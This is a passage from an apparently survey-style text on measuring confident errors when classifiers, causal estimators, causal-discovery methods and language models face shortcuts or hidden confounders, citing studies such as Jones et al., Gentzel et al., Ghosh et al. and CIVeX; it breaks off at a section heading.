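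Ding and colleagues trained on 2,000 notes, with positive rates of 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC. They divided the MIMIC rate by the Washington rate, so α was 0.4 in training. They tested on sets of 500 notes with α from 0 to 10. The number of notes ruled out some combinations of α and source sizes, which left 1,287 settings.

One test compared an ordinary classifier with one that used a backdoor adjustment. The adjusted classifier is trained on both the text and its source. At test time it computes a prediction for each possible source and averages them, so it never uses the true source directly. When the only input was which words appeared, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality, was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the adjusted classifier and between 0.87 and 0.95 for the ordinary one. The adjustment lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the training pattern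 was stronger in the test data, and raised it by 0.02 to 0.04 when the pattern was far enough in the other direction. This measure has no threshold, so it doesn't show how many errors either classifier made with high confidence.

### A protocol for measuring confident errors

A test that does show this could run as follows:

1. Train models at several strengths, for example with the shortcut matching the label in 50%, 75%, 90% and 98% of cases. The 50% models are the control, because they show how many errors occur without a pattern. Keep the number of cases and the frequency of each label the same throughout.
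2. Repeat the training several times at each strength, since results can vary between runs.
3. Choose the confidence threshold on held-out data with the same pattern as the training data, and freeze it. An operator who doesn't know about the shortcut would have only such data.
4. Test each model with the pattern intact, with the shortcut unrelated to the label, and with the pattern reversed.
5. For each combination of label and shortcut, report the confident-error rate, the accepted-error rate and the unflagged share, along with coverage and the false-alarm rate.

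Tests should plant the confounder at several strengths because a weak correlation with the label may do no visible harm. Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* that networks relied little on a confounder when it correlated weakly with the label, and more as the correlation grew. Performance dropped by up to 50% on medical data. The harshest condition reverses the correlation at test time. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, using product reviews in which the source "Amazon" goes with positive opinions in training and mostly negative ones at test.

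Reporting by combination also reduces the work in the fourth step. If the evaluator changes only how common each combination is, the cases within each combination stay the same, and so do the model's error rate and coverage on them. One test set with plenty of cases of every combination is then enough to calculate the results for any strength. In the earlier example of a flipped shortcut with a stable feature, the confident-error rate is 25% where the shortcut misleads and zero where it doesn't. The overall rate is therefore 2.5% when the shortcut misleads in a tenth of cases, 12.5% when it misleads in half and 22.5% when it misleads in nine-tenths. Dividing the overall confident-error rate by the overall coverage gives the accepted-error rate.

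This also explains a result in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which measures "coverage", or how often a set of possible answers contains the right one. The paper set its thresholds at a shortcut correlation of 0.95 and then varied the correlation in the test. Coverage in the worst group varied by at most 0.037, even with one threshold for all groups. Coverage should be this stable when only the sizes of the groups change. The paper states that it did not test changes within the groups.

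The fifth step is less informative for small groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, freeze their thresholds in the same way and report a group's accepted-error rate only if the model accepted at least 25 images from that group. Even with no errors among 25 accepted answers, the true rate could be as high as 11%.

#### What else sampling changes

Selecting cases can change more than the planted pattern. To get a 98% match from natural data, an evaluator must discard most of the cases that break the pattern, so the control models must be trained on a reduced set too. The selected attribute also comes with other differences. For example, patients with a chest tube are often sicker than those without one, so their X-rays may differ in many ways besides the tube.

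Selecting training data to plant a confounder can also create unintended correlations. Delzer and Bender selected tissue images from two hospitals so that the hospital correlated with the presence of cancer. A few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and after the selection every image with a bar belonged to the same class. In their set of portraits, background colour seems to have become correlated with blond hair. A model trained on these data could learn the accidental shortcut instead of the intended one.

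They also built a second version of most datasets, in which the shortcut was rare in one class and evenly split in the other. This lowered the shortcut's overall frequency from 50% to 26%, so comparing the two versions mixes the effect of a weaker pattern with that of a rarer shortcut.

The data from each source may already be a selected sample. The team that assembled the clinical notes deliberately chose many of them to include more patients with risk factors. Ding and colleagues therefore think the gap between 41.1% and 19.8% probably reflects how that team chose notes at each site rather than how common drug abuse was there. Adding an artificial mark at random avoids most of these problems, but the mark may be much easier to learn than a real shortcut.

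### How abstaining affects the worst group

Jones and colleagues trained standard classifiers on five datasets and examined what happens to each combination of label and shortcut as a model abstains more. The worst group in each dataset is the combination with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case.

| Dataset | Size | Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy as the model abstains more |
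|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photos | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Support device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

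Average accuracy rose on all five, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that abstention worked. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The error rate on accepted predictions fell by less than a third in the worst group and by almost four-fifths in the next-worst.

On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy started below 50% and fell with every increase in the threshold. Raising the threshold can't add wrong answers, but in this group it removed right answers at a faster rate than wrong ones, so a larger share of the remaining answers was wrong.

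#### The margin distribution

To explain these results, the paper combines confidence and correctness into one number, the margin. The margin is the model's confidence in its answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. With a threshold of 1 (a probability of about 0.88), the model answers correctly when the margin is 1 or more, answers incorrectly when it is −1 or less, and abstains in between.

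The table shows three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage | Confident-error rate | Unflagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 77% | 36% | 8% | 23% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% | 31% | 45% |

The group in the middle row resembles the worst group on MultiNLI, and the group in the bottom row resembles the worst group on CelebA. All three groups have the same threshold and spread of margins. Only the average margin differs, yet the unflagged share triples from the top row to the bottom.

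Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for margins that meet two conditions, both of which bell curves satisfy. The margins must be symmetric around their average, and each further step to the left of the average must cut the remaining tail by at least as large a fraction as the step before. Under these conditions, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if it is at least 50% at full coverage, and never improves if it is below 50% there.

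Accepted right answers lie in the right tail of the curve and accepted errors in the left tail. When the average margin is positive, the left cut-off is farther from the average than the right one. A tail shrinks proportionally faster the farther out it starts, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of the errors than of the right answers. When the average is negative, it removes a larger share of the right answers.

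The theorem doesn't cover every case in the experiments. In Waterbirds and the X-rays, the worst group was more than 50% accurate at full coverage, but its margins were skewed towards confident errors instead of symmetric. That group's accuracy rose and then fell as the model abstained more.

#### A fair comparison between groups

A group that starts with more errors will usually end with more, so a gap between groups doesn't prove that the confidence score widened it. Jones and colleagues therefore compare each model with a hypothetical one that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. On average, this reference gives every group the same unflagged share of errors and the same false-alarm rate.

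Suppose the first group in the table above makes up 90% of the population and the second makes up 10%. The reference would be right on 87% of the answers it accepts in the second group, but the actual figure is 77%. The real classifiers also did substantially worse than their references in the worst group. The paper proves that this shortfall occurs at every threshold if the margins of the two groups follow the same suitably shaped curve, with one shifted to the left. The X-ray data came close to meeting this condition.

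When a predictor abstains more often for some groups, more people in those groups face a slower process or get no answer. Rabanser and Papernot recommend breaking down results by sensitive attribute and checking confidence scores for spurious correlations. They also warn that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people it would rather not serve.

### Training for equal accuracy

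Because the problem starts with unequal accuracy across groups at full coverage, Jones and colleagues tried to remove that inequality by training with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. The groups' margins became much more similar. Abstaining more then consistently improved accuracy in the worst group, at about the same rate as the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

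Group DRO requires a group label for every training case, so someone must already have identified the shortcut and labelled which cases contain it. People have rarely done this for the shortcuts that cause silent failures.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, rebalances training data without using group labels. A trained network handles the cases that fit a shortcut with one shared rule but has to memorise the exceptions individually, so its predictions on them are easier to change. Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every training image and uses the images whose predictions flip to rebalance the data. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

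Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods under harder conditions, with 800 training images for most datasets and 8 in each rare group. The methods included group DRO and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD edits an image until the classifier's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class has also changed. If only the shortcut has changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

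The table shows accuracy on the four datasets with a 98% match in both classes. The validation data contain the planted pattern. The last three columns give test accuracy in the worst group.

| Task and shortcut | Validation accuracy | Worst group, uncorrected | After group DRO | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 97.5% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
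| Smiling or not; opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond or not; gender | 92.0% | 38.2% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast of the hospital | 99.0% | 9.2% | 53.9% | 45.9% |

The problem did not show up in validation accuracy. The tissue classifier had the best validation score of the four but misclassified about nine out of ten test images in its worst group.

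CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests, but the comparison favours it somewhat. Its teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such teacher. Bender also helped develop CFKD. Group DRO may have done worse because the researchers applied it to classifiers that had already learned the shortcut, whereas it normally replaces ordinary training.

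The shortage of rare cases also affected the choice of settings. The validation data had only two images per rare group, so the measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering images according to which regions had influenced the classifier. This produced no usable labels for gender, and on the smiling faces, only 20% of the labels in one rare group were correct.

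### Calibration and reliance on shortcuts

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still depend on a shortcut, as the flipped-shortcut examples showed. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, make the stronger claim that better-calibrated language classifiers rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text datasets. They counted a prediction as shortcut-driven if the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. These shortcuts occur naturally in the text and were not planted. For example, a question classifier put "What do bats eat?" in the description category instead of the entity category.

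The results on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, fit the claim. BERT had the largest share of shortcut-driven predictions (67%) and the lowest calibration error (0.11). BART and DeBERTa each had a share of about 54% and a calibration error of 0.22.

The pattern is much less consistent across the other datasets. When the five models are ranked within each dataset, more shortcuts clearly go with better calibration only on CoLA and on SST-2, a set of film reviews. The same relation appears weakly on a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, and is absent or slightly reversed on four other datasets. On TREC, the set of questions, BERT relied most on shortcuts (97%) and was by far the worst calibrated (0.39). On AG News, the news dataset, all five models had the same calibration error.

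The measure of shortcuts is also broad enough to count "awesome" as a shortcut for a positive opinion, although the word is good evidence of one. A high share of shortcut-driven predictions therefore doesn't prove that a model would fail on other data. The study's comparison of calibration and shortcuts doesn't include a distribution shift that would make the shortcuts fail.

The results do support the weaker claim that a low calibration error is no evidence against shortcuts. On AG News, 92% to 97% of predictions were driven by shortcuts, yet the calibration error was only 0.01. These shortcuts mostly led to right answers, so high confidence was justified as long as the data stayed the same.

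### How much recent work reports confidence

Most studies that plant a confounder report only accuracy or a similar score. Accuracy sets an upper limit on the confident-error rate but doesn't determine it. The uncorrected classifier for squares misclassified 48.9% of the balanced test images, so its confident-error rate could be anything from zero to 48.9%, depending on its confidence in those answers.

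Few studies from 2025 and 2026 both control a shortcut and report confidence. They include Kina and Petersen's study of calibration and chest drains, the paper on sets of possible answers, and two other experiments. None appears to report all three error rates for each combination of label and shortcut.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta come closest, since they report both coverage and accepted-error rates by group, but they planted nothing in the training data. They took three existing models that classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions, and tested them on Waterbirds, where the background may or may not suit the bird. One of their confidence scores was the top class's lead over the runner-up. With this score and a target coverage of 80%, the group with the lowest coverage was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Experiments with the same bird on different backgrounds confirmed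 that the background affected the lead.

The extra abstentions on birds in unusual places didn't separate wrong answers from right ones well enough, though abstaining more often there could be useful because that is where a shortcut misleads. For one model, 28.1% of the accepted answers in the worst group were wrong, compared with 22.7% for a reference that ignores groups.

Using the raw score of the top class instead of its lead reduced the coverage gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among all accepted answers by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which contains photographs of objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error rate among accepted answers in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because adding random noise to a confidence score also makes coverage more equal across groups. For one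 of the three models on NICO++, adding noise did at least as well as using the raw score on both coverage gap and errors.

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) planted a colour shortcut in the training data. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and coloured 50%, 95% or 100% of the images according to class. They then tested three networks, trained separately on the same data, on the digit 0, which belongs to none of the classes. When the shortcut was strong, each network gave its prediction with almost complete confidence, but the networks often predicted different classes. A threshold on a single network's confidence would accept these predictions, but averaging the three networks' outputs would give much lower confidence.

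These figures cover only the least confident fifth of predictions, so they don't show how often the networks agreed on a wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the full colouring with a single coloured pixel in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training. Because every answer to a picture of a 0 is wrong, the experiment can't show how many correct answers a flag based on disagreement would reject.

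## Simulations with a hidden confounder in causal inference

A causal analysis has to estimate what would happen if someone intervened, for example by giving a patient a drug, whereas the classifiers trained with planted shortcuts only had to predict a label. Its confident errors are narrow intervals that miss the true effect, or high probabilities for causal links that don't exist. Evaluators need to know the true effect to detect these errors, so they simulate data with an effect and a confounder they chose, or selectively discard patients from a randomised trial.

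### Why more data can make it worse

Suppose each unit of general fitness raises an outcome by 0.5, and treated patients are on average 0.4 units fitter than untreated ones. An analysis that leaves out fitness will overestimate the treatment effect by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Popdonchev (2026) points out in *Benchmarking the Unobserved* that a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this bias.

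The table assumes a bias of 0.2, a standard error of 2/√n for n patients, and a treatment with no effect at all.

| Patients | Standard error | 95% interval around the average estimate | Intervals that contain the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.19 to 0.59 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.24 | almost none |

The width of the interval reflects only sampling error, so the interval narrows around the wrong value as the sample grows. Because the true effect is zero, every interval that misses it also excludes zero and counts as an unflagged error. The confident-error rate therefore rises from 17% to 52% and then to almost 100%, even though the estimate's root-mean-square error falls from 0.28 to 0.20. A test on 100 patients would make the problem look mild, so a report on interval coverage should give the sample size as well as the strength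 of the confounder.

A stronger confounder has a similar effect at a fixed sample size. *Index Date Imputation for Survival Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2025) simulated 200 treated patients and a pool of 800 outside patients for comparison. A hidden trait affected both group membership and survival time, and the treatment had no effect. As the trait's standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1, the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true effect fell from 91.1% to 67.8% to 0.8%. At the highest setting, almost every analysis would have wrongly reported a treatment effect.

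Intervals can also miss the true effect too often even when the analyst has measured every confounder. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) compared machine-learning models as components of a standard effect estimator. As the samples grew, coverage came close to the nominal level for two recent models but stayed too low for conventional ones. A test of hidden confounding therefore needs a control run with the confounder's effect set to zero.

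### Confounding a randomised trial on purpose

Simulated data may be much simpler than real data. A randomised trial has real patients and real outcomes, and because chance decides who gets the treatment, comparing the two arms gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, describe how to add confounding to such a trial and keep the original estimate as the answer key:

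1. Choose a characteristic that is related to the outcome, and set a probability of treatment for each of its values.
2. For each patient, draw "treated" or "untreated" with that probability.
3. Keep the patient if the draw matches what happened in the trial, and discard the patient otherwise.

In this made-up trial of 1,000 patients, the evaluator draws "treated" with a probability of 80% for severe cases and 20% for mild ones.

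| | Treated, in trial | Untreated, in trial | Treated, kept | Untreated, kept | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 250 | 250 | 200 | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 250 | 250 | 50 | 200 | 80% | 70% |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 points in both groups. But among the 500 patients kept, 56% of the treated and 64% of the untreated recover, so the drug appears harmful. An analyst who compares patients of equal severity still gets the right answer. If the evaluator deletes the severity column, the estimate is −8 points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to 1. That interval excludes the true effect of 10 points, but it counts as flagged because it includes zero. With ten times as many patients, the interval would run from about −11 to −5. It would then exclude zero, and the estimate would have the wrong sign without being flagged.

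Gentzel and colleagues tested seven methods on 37 datasets, 15 of them from randomised trials. The methods had access to the characteristic that caused the confounding. Their errors were mostly centred near zero, and they performed similarly on the trial data. They differed more on datasets with artificial outcomes, so a ranking based on those may not apply to real outcomes. The study scored each method by how far its estimate was from the reference effect, which doesn't measure how often an interval would have missed that effect. Gentzel and colleagues mention hiding the characteristic as another use of the technique.

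#### When the test causes the error

Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, found that this procedure can change the average effect when the arms of the trial are unequal in size. If only 30% of the patients in the example had received the drug, the procedure would keep 38% of the severe cases (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 62% of the mild ones, so severe cases would make up 38% of the new dataset instead of half. If the drug helped severe cases by 20 points and mild cases not at all, the average effect would be 10 points in the trial but 7.6 in the new dataset. A method that correctly estimated 7.6 would then appear to be wrong when compared with the trial result.

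Keith and colleagues' correction divides each patient's chance of being kept by the share of the trial that received the same treatment, which keeps severe and mild cases in their original proportions. They compared the two procedures on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, using an estimator with the right variables and equation.

| Simulated trial | Coverage of 95% intervals, original procedure | Coverage, corrected procedure |
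|---|---|---|
| One characteristic, 30% treated | 0% | 97% |
| One characteristic, 50% treated | 98% | 98% |
| Five characteristics, nonlinear | 0% | 98% |

An evaluator using the original procedure could have blamed a sound method for being confidently wrong in every run. Checking whether an ideal estimator passes the test, as Keith and colleagues did, would reveal the fault in the procedure.

They also applied the corrected procedure to a real experiment with about 70,000 observations, in which a search engine for research papers swapped the order of two buttons. They used the pages for physics and medicine papers and made each paper's field the confounder. The methods received only the words of the title and abstract, not the field itself, but a simple classifier could identify the field from those words almost perfectly.

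Without adjustment, the estimates were off by 21% of the true effect on average. Adjusting for the field itself reduced this to 12%, and the best methods that used the words did about as well. Three methods built on linear models did worse than no adjustment, with average errors from 47% to 191%. Yet the linear models predicted who received the treatment and who clicked about as well as the better models did. Good predictions of the treatment and the outcome therefore don't guarantee a good estimate of the effect.

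### Allowing for a confounder nobody measured

An analyst who suspects a hidden confounder can run a sensitivity analysis to calculate how large the bias could be for a confounder of a given strength. Analysts can't determine that strength from the data, so they often assume the hidden confounder is no stronger than one of the variables they measured.

Popdonchev's bachelor's thesis tested this practice with simulations of 2,000 cases, five measured variables of equal strength and one hidden confounder unrelated to them. The calculated limit on the bias held in nearly every dataset while the confounder was weak. It held in fewer than 95% of datasets once the confounder reached about 0.80 times the strength of a measured variable, in half at 0.94 times, and in 29% when the confounder was as strong as a measured variable.

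As the limit failed, all five statistics that the software reports became more reassuring. One of them is how strong a confounder would have to be to cancel the estimated effect. The hidden confounder in these simulations inflated the estimate, and canceling a larger estimate takes a stronger hypothetical confounder. No threshold on such a statistic could have flagged the failures, because the statistic looked best where the limit was least reliable.

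The limit held again in nearly all datasets when the confounder had a correlation of about 0.3 with one measured variable. But an analyst can't check that correlation without measuring the confounder. Popdonchev recommends reporting results for confounders one, two, three and five times as strong as the chosen variable. Assuming too strong a confounder makes a sound result look fragile, a false alarm the analyst can see, whereas assuming too weak a confounder produces an unflagged error. The measured variables in these simulations were independent of one another, which is rare in real data.

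*A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) used a different method and found the same dependence on the assumed strength of hidden confounding. Its 95% intervals could contain the true value far too rarely when the analyst assumed no hidden confounding or underestimated it.

#### Models trained on confounded simulations

A newer approach trains a neural network on a very large number of simulated datasets, some with hidden confounders, in which the true effect is known. The network then estimates the effect in a new dataset directly. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *Do-PFN* that their network is appropriately uncertain when the data can't determine the effect, and slightly underconfident when the data can.

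*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) trained another network of this type to estimate the effect of every variable in a table. This network had more trouble with hidden confounders. On linear simulations, the correlation between its estimates and the true effects was 0.95 without hidden confounders and 0.74 with them. For variables that had no effect, its average error was 0.02 standard deviations of the outcome without hidden confounders and 0.17 with them.

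Flaxman and colleagues also show that if several causal models fit the data equally well, the estimate from an ideal network of this kind would approach the average of the models' effects as the data grew without limit. The average is weighted by how common each model was in the training simulations, so the estimate would depend on how much hidden confounding the designers chose to simulate, and more data would not correct a poor choice.

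### False links in causal discovery

All the methods so far estimate the size of an effect, whereas causal discovery tries to work out which variables affect which. A Bayesian version gives a probability to every possible diagram of arrows between the variables. The probability of one arrow is the sum of the probabilities of all the diagrams that contain it. Most such methods assume no hidden common causes. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova, 2026) studies what happens to these probabilities when that assumption is false.

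#### The threshold for a false link

In the simulations, all relations are linear and all noise is Gaussian. A hidden variable affects two observed variables, which makes them correlated even though the true causal graph has no arrow between them. The method can explain this correlation only by adding an arrow.

Let ρ be the correlation that remains after accounting for the known causes of the variable at the arrow's head, and N the number of cases. Adding the arrow improves the fit but incurs a penalty for complexity. For large samples, the diagram with the arrow scores higher when

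N × log(1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)) > log N

The left side is close to N × ρ², so the critical correlation is approximately

ρc ≈ √(log N ÷ N)

The threshold correlation is about 0.11 for 500 cases and 0.04 for 5,000. A hidden confounder that produces a correlation of 0.05 is therefore strong enough to create a false arrow in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. The logarithm of the odds for the arrow is half the difference between the two sides of the inequality. Ignoring sampling noise and a constant term, the odds at a correlation of 0.05 are about 12 to 1 against the arrow with 500 cases, 7 to 1 in favour with 5,000 and more than 10²⁴ to 1 in favour with 50,000.

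Without a confounder, more data would help, because chance correlations shrink in proportion to 1/√N, slightly faster than the threshold, and so become less likely to exceed it. A correlation due to a confounder doesn't shrink as N grows. The method correctly detects the correlation, but the correct explanation isn't among the candidate diagrams.

#### Colliders and equivalent diagrams

The surrounding arrows determine whether the method's output shows any uncertainty about the false arrow. Some diagrams are equivalent, meaning that no amount of observational data can distinguish them. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are correlated but become independent once B is held fixed. The method gives each diagram a third of the probability. If the first is true, A → B gets a probability of only one-third, and B → C gets two-thirds because it also appears in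 the third diagram.

In the diagram A → B ← C, B is a collider, a variable with two causes that have no arrow between them. A and C are independent, but they become correlated once B is held fixed. No other diagram of the three variables implies this pattern, so with enough data both arrows get a probability close to 100%. Two diagrams are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders.

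A hidden confounder of A and C makes the method add an arrow between them, so it can no longer identify this collider. All three pairs are then connected, and the six possible diagrams are equivalent. Each true arrow appears in half of them, so its probability falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Ghosh and colleagues call this a noisy failure because the analyst can tell from the low probabilities that something is wrong. But those probabilities show uncertainty only about the direction of the arrows. All six diagrams connect A and C, so the method still assigns a probability of nearly 100% to a link that doesn't exist.

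Adding one more variable can remove the warning. Let the true diagram be D → A → B ← C, again with a hidden confounder of A and C. Without the confounder, the direction of the arrow between D and A is uncertain, because reversing it gives an equivalent diagram. With the confounder, the method gives the false arrow C → A a higher probability than its reverse, because accounting for D removes some of the noise in A and strengthens the remaining correlation. In the resulting diagram, A is a collider, because it has two causes, D and C, with no arrow between them. No other diagram is equivalent to this one, so every arrow gets a high probability, including the false one, which Ghosh and colleagues call a silent failure. The true arrow D → A even becomes more certain than it was without the confounder.

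#### What the simulations found

They tested these predictions on diagrams of five variables, few enough to calculate the probability of every possible diagram exactly. For each of four local structures, they drew 20 combinations of a diagram and a confounded pair, and simulated ten datasets of 5,000 cases for each combination. The table compares the averages without a confounder and with one of strength 0.8. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads across diagrams.

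| Local structure | Type of failure | False arrow | True arrows | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has colliders; the false arrow can keep or add to them | Silent | 0.02 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 1.72 → 1.67 |
| Has colliders; the false arrow reduces them either way | Noisy | 0.08 → 0.61 | 0.85 → 0.62 | 1.72 → 2.90 |
| No colliders; the false arrow can create one | Silent | 0.02 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.70 | 2.81 → 2.29 |
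| No colliders; the false arrow can't create one | Noisy | 0.03 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 2.86 → 2.80 |

In the first row, the false arrow gets about the same probability as the true ones, and nothing else changes much. In the second row, the true arrows lose probability, and the entropy rises from that of about 6 equally likely diagrams to that of about 18.

In the third row, arguably the worst, the false arrow has a higher average probability than the true ones. The entropy also falls, so the confounder makes the whole result look more certain. A threshold of 0.80 would tend to accept the false arrow and reject many of the true ones.

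The last row is a weak example of a warning because the true arrows have low probabilities with or without the confounder. An analyst therefore cannot use these low probabilities to tell whether a confounder is present. Ghosh and colleagues note that an analyst has no unconfounded version of the data for comparison.

The result also depends on the confounder's strength. In one silent example, the entropy rose as the confounder approached the critical strength, where diagrams with and without the false arrow fit about equally well, then fell as the confounder grew stronger. A test at only one strength near the critical value would suggest that the method signals confounding, although that signal disappears when the confounder is stronger.

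These results cover five variables with linear relations and one hidden confounder that affects exactly two of them. Larger problems require approximate calculations, which might behave differently. Some other discovery methods allow for hidden common causes and can mark a link as possibly due to one, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test them.

### Approving actions on the basis of confounded records

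*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) introduces Causal-ToolBench, a benchmark built around software agents that propose actions such as adding an index to a database or restarting a service. Each case includes simulated records of past actions and their outcomes. The simulation sets the action's true effect, which is harmful in a little under half of the cases with strong confounding.

In these simulations, a hidden factor affected both whether someone took the action and how well it turned out. Rovai chose the factor's direction so that harmful actions looked better than they were and helpful ones looked worse. A method has to approve the action or withhold approval. The false-execution rate is the share of all cases in which the method approves a harmful action, so it is a confident-error rate.

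Two of the methods tested, PolicyGate and CIVeX, receive the records and a causal diagram that marks where hidden confounding may exist. PolicyGate ignores the diagram and relies on the association in the records. CIVeX uses the diagram to check whether the records can determine the action's effect. If they can't, CIVeX requests an experiment when the action is cheap and reversible, and otherwise abstains. If they can, it approves the action only when a 95% lower limit on the effect is at least zero.

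| Strength of hidden factor | PolicyGate | CIVeX | Refusing every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2.0 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2.5 | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3.0 | 44.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4.0 | 45.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PolicyGate's errors rise steeply between strengths of 2.0 and 3.0, where the hidden factor becomes strong enough to reverse the apparent effect in most cases. At 4.0, PolicyGate approves nearly every harmful action. These are very strong confounders. At 2.5, an increase of one standard deviation in the hidden factor multiplies the odds that someone took the action by about 12, and at 4.0 by about 55. At 0.5, the same increase multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and PolicyGate makes no errors and scores higher than CIVeX on overall benefit.

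Refusing every action would also give a rate of zero, so false alarms matter too. In the main test, at a confounding strength of 2.5, 54.5% of the actions were helpful and CIVeX approved 39.4% of all actions, so it withheld approval from 28% of the helpful ones. Under weaker confounding, it withheld approval from 40% of the helpful actions.

Under strong confounding, CIVeX outperformed blanket refusal only because it could request experiments, for which the benchmark supplied data from a perfect randomised trial. Without that option, CIVeX approved nothing and scored exactly the same as refusing every action. It could use the causal diagram to determine when the records were unreliable, but it needed new data to determine which actions were safe.

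There were no errors in the main test's 1,890 cases, which would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.16% if the cases were independent. But they came from seven runs of the simulation, and Rovai recommends using the limit of 43% that comes from treating each run as a single observation.

The result assumes a correct causal diagram. The diagram CIVeX received already marked the confounding, so CIVeX did not discover the hidden factor in the data. Rovai's proof that the chance of approving a harmful action is at most 5% also assumes the diagram is correct.

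In a further test, Rovai used wrong diagrams that labelled some or all of the measured confounders as hidden, which made CIVeX more cautious. It still approved no harmful actions, and its correct approvals fell from 32.4% of cases to 17.9%. The opposite mistake, leaving a hidden confounder out of the diagram, is the dangerous one. CIVeX would then adjust for the measured variables and calculate its lower limit from a biased estimate. With enough records and a strong enough confounder, that limit would be above zero for a harmful action, and CIVeX would approve it.

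## Language models answering unfamiliar and causal questions

CIVeX received a causal diagram that marked where hidden confounding might exist. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a diet prevents headaches usually supplies a few sentences and no diagram, so the model has to identify any confounder itself. It may also lack the knowledge to answer. In either case, the user gets a warning only if the model's uncertainty appears in its answer or in a score that someone extracts from it.

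### Four ways to obtain a confidence

An evaluator can ask a language model for a percentage, read the probabilities it assigns to its words, compare repeated answers, or see whether it declines to answer.

A stated percentage is the easiest confidence measure to get because it works with any chatbot and any question. Its timing matters as well as its wording. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a confidence given before the model reasons can only estimate its chance of solving the question, whereas one given afterwards can take account of the answer it gave. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the ideal confidence before each attempt is 75%, while the ideal confidence afterwards is 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones.

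Word probabilities come from inside the model, and many companies don't reveal them. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure confidence on yes-or-no questions, rescaling the values for "yes" and "no" to add up to 100%. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, "no" 0.20 and all other words 0.20, its confidence in "yes" is 75%. The method works less well for longer answers, because a model can split its probability between "Paris" and "the capital is Paris", and neither value then reflects its full confidence in the city.

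Kumar and colleagues also measured agreement across five differently worded prompts and across several models. With five yes-or-no answers, the majority's share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so only unanimous answers meet a threshold of 0.90.

A refusal gives no confidence score. It shows only that the model's confidence fell below an unstated threshold, which training and scoring rules influence. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and a refusal scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If wrong answers lose no points, the model should always guess.

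### When is a question unfamiliar?

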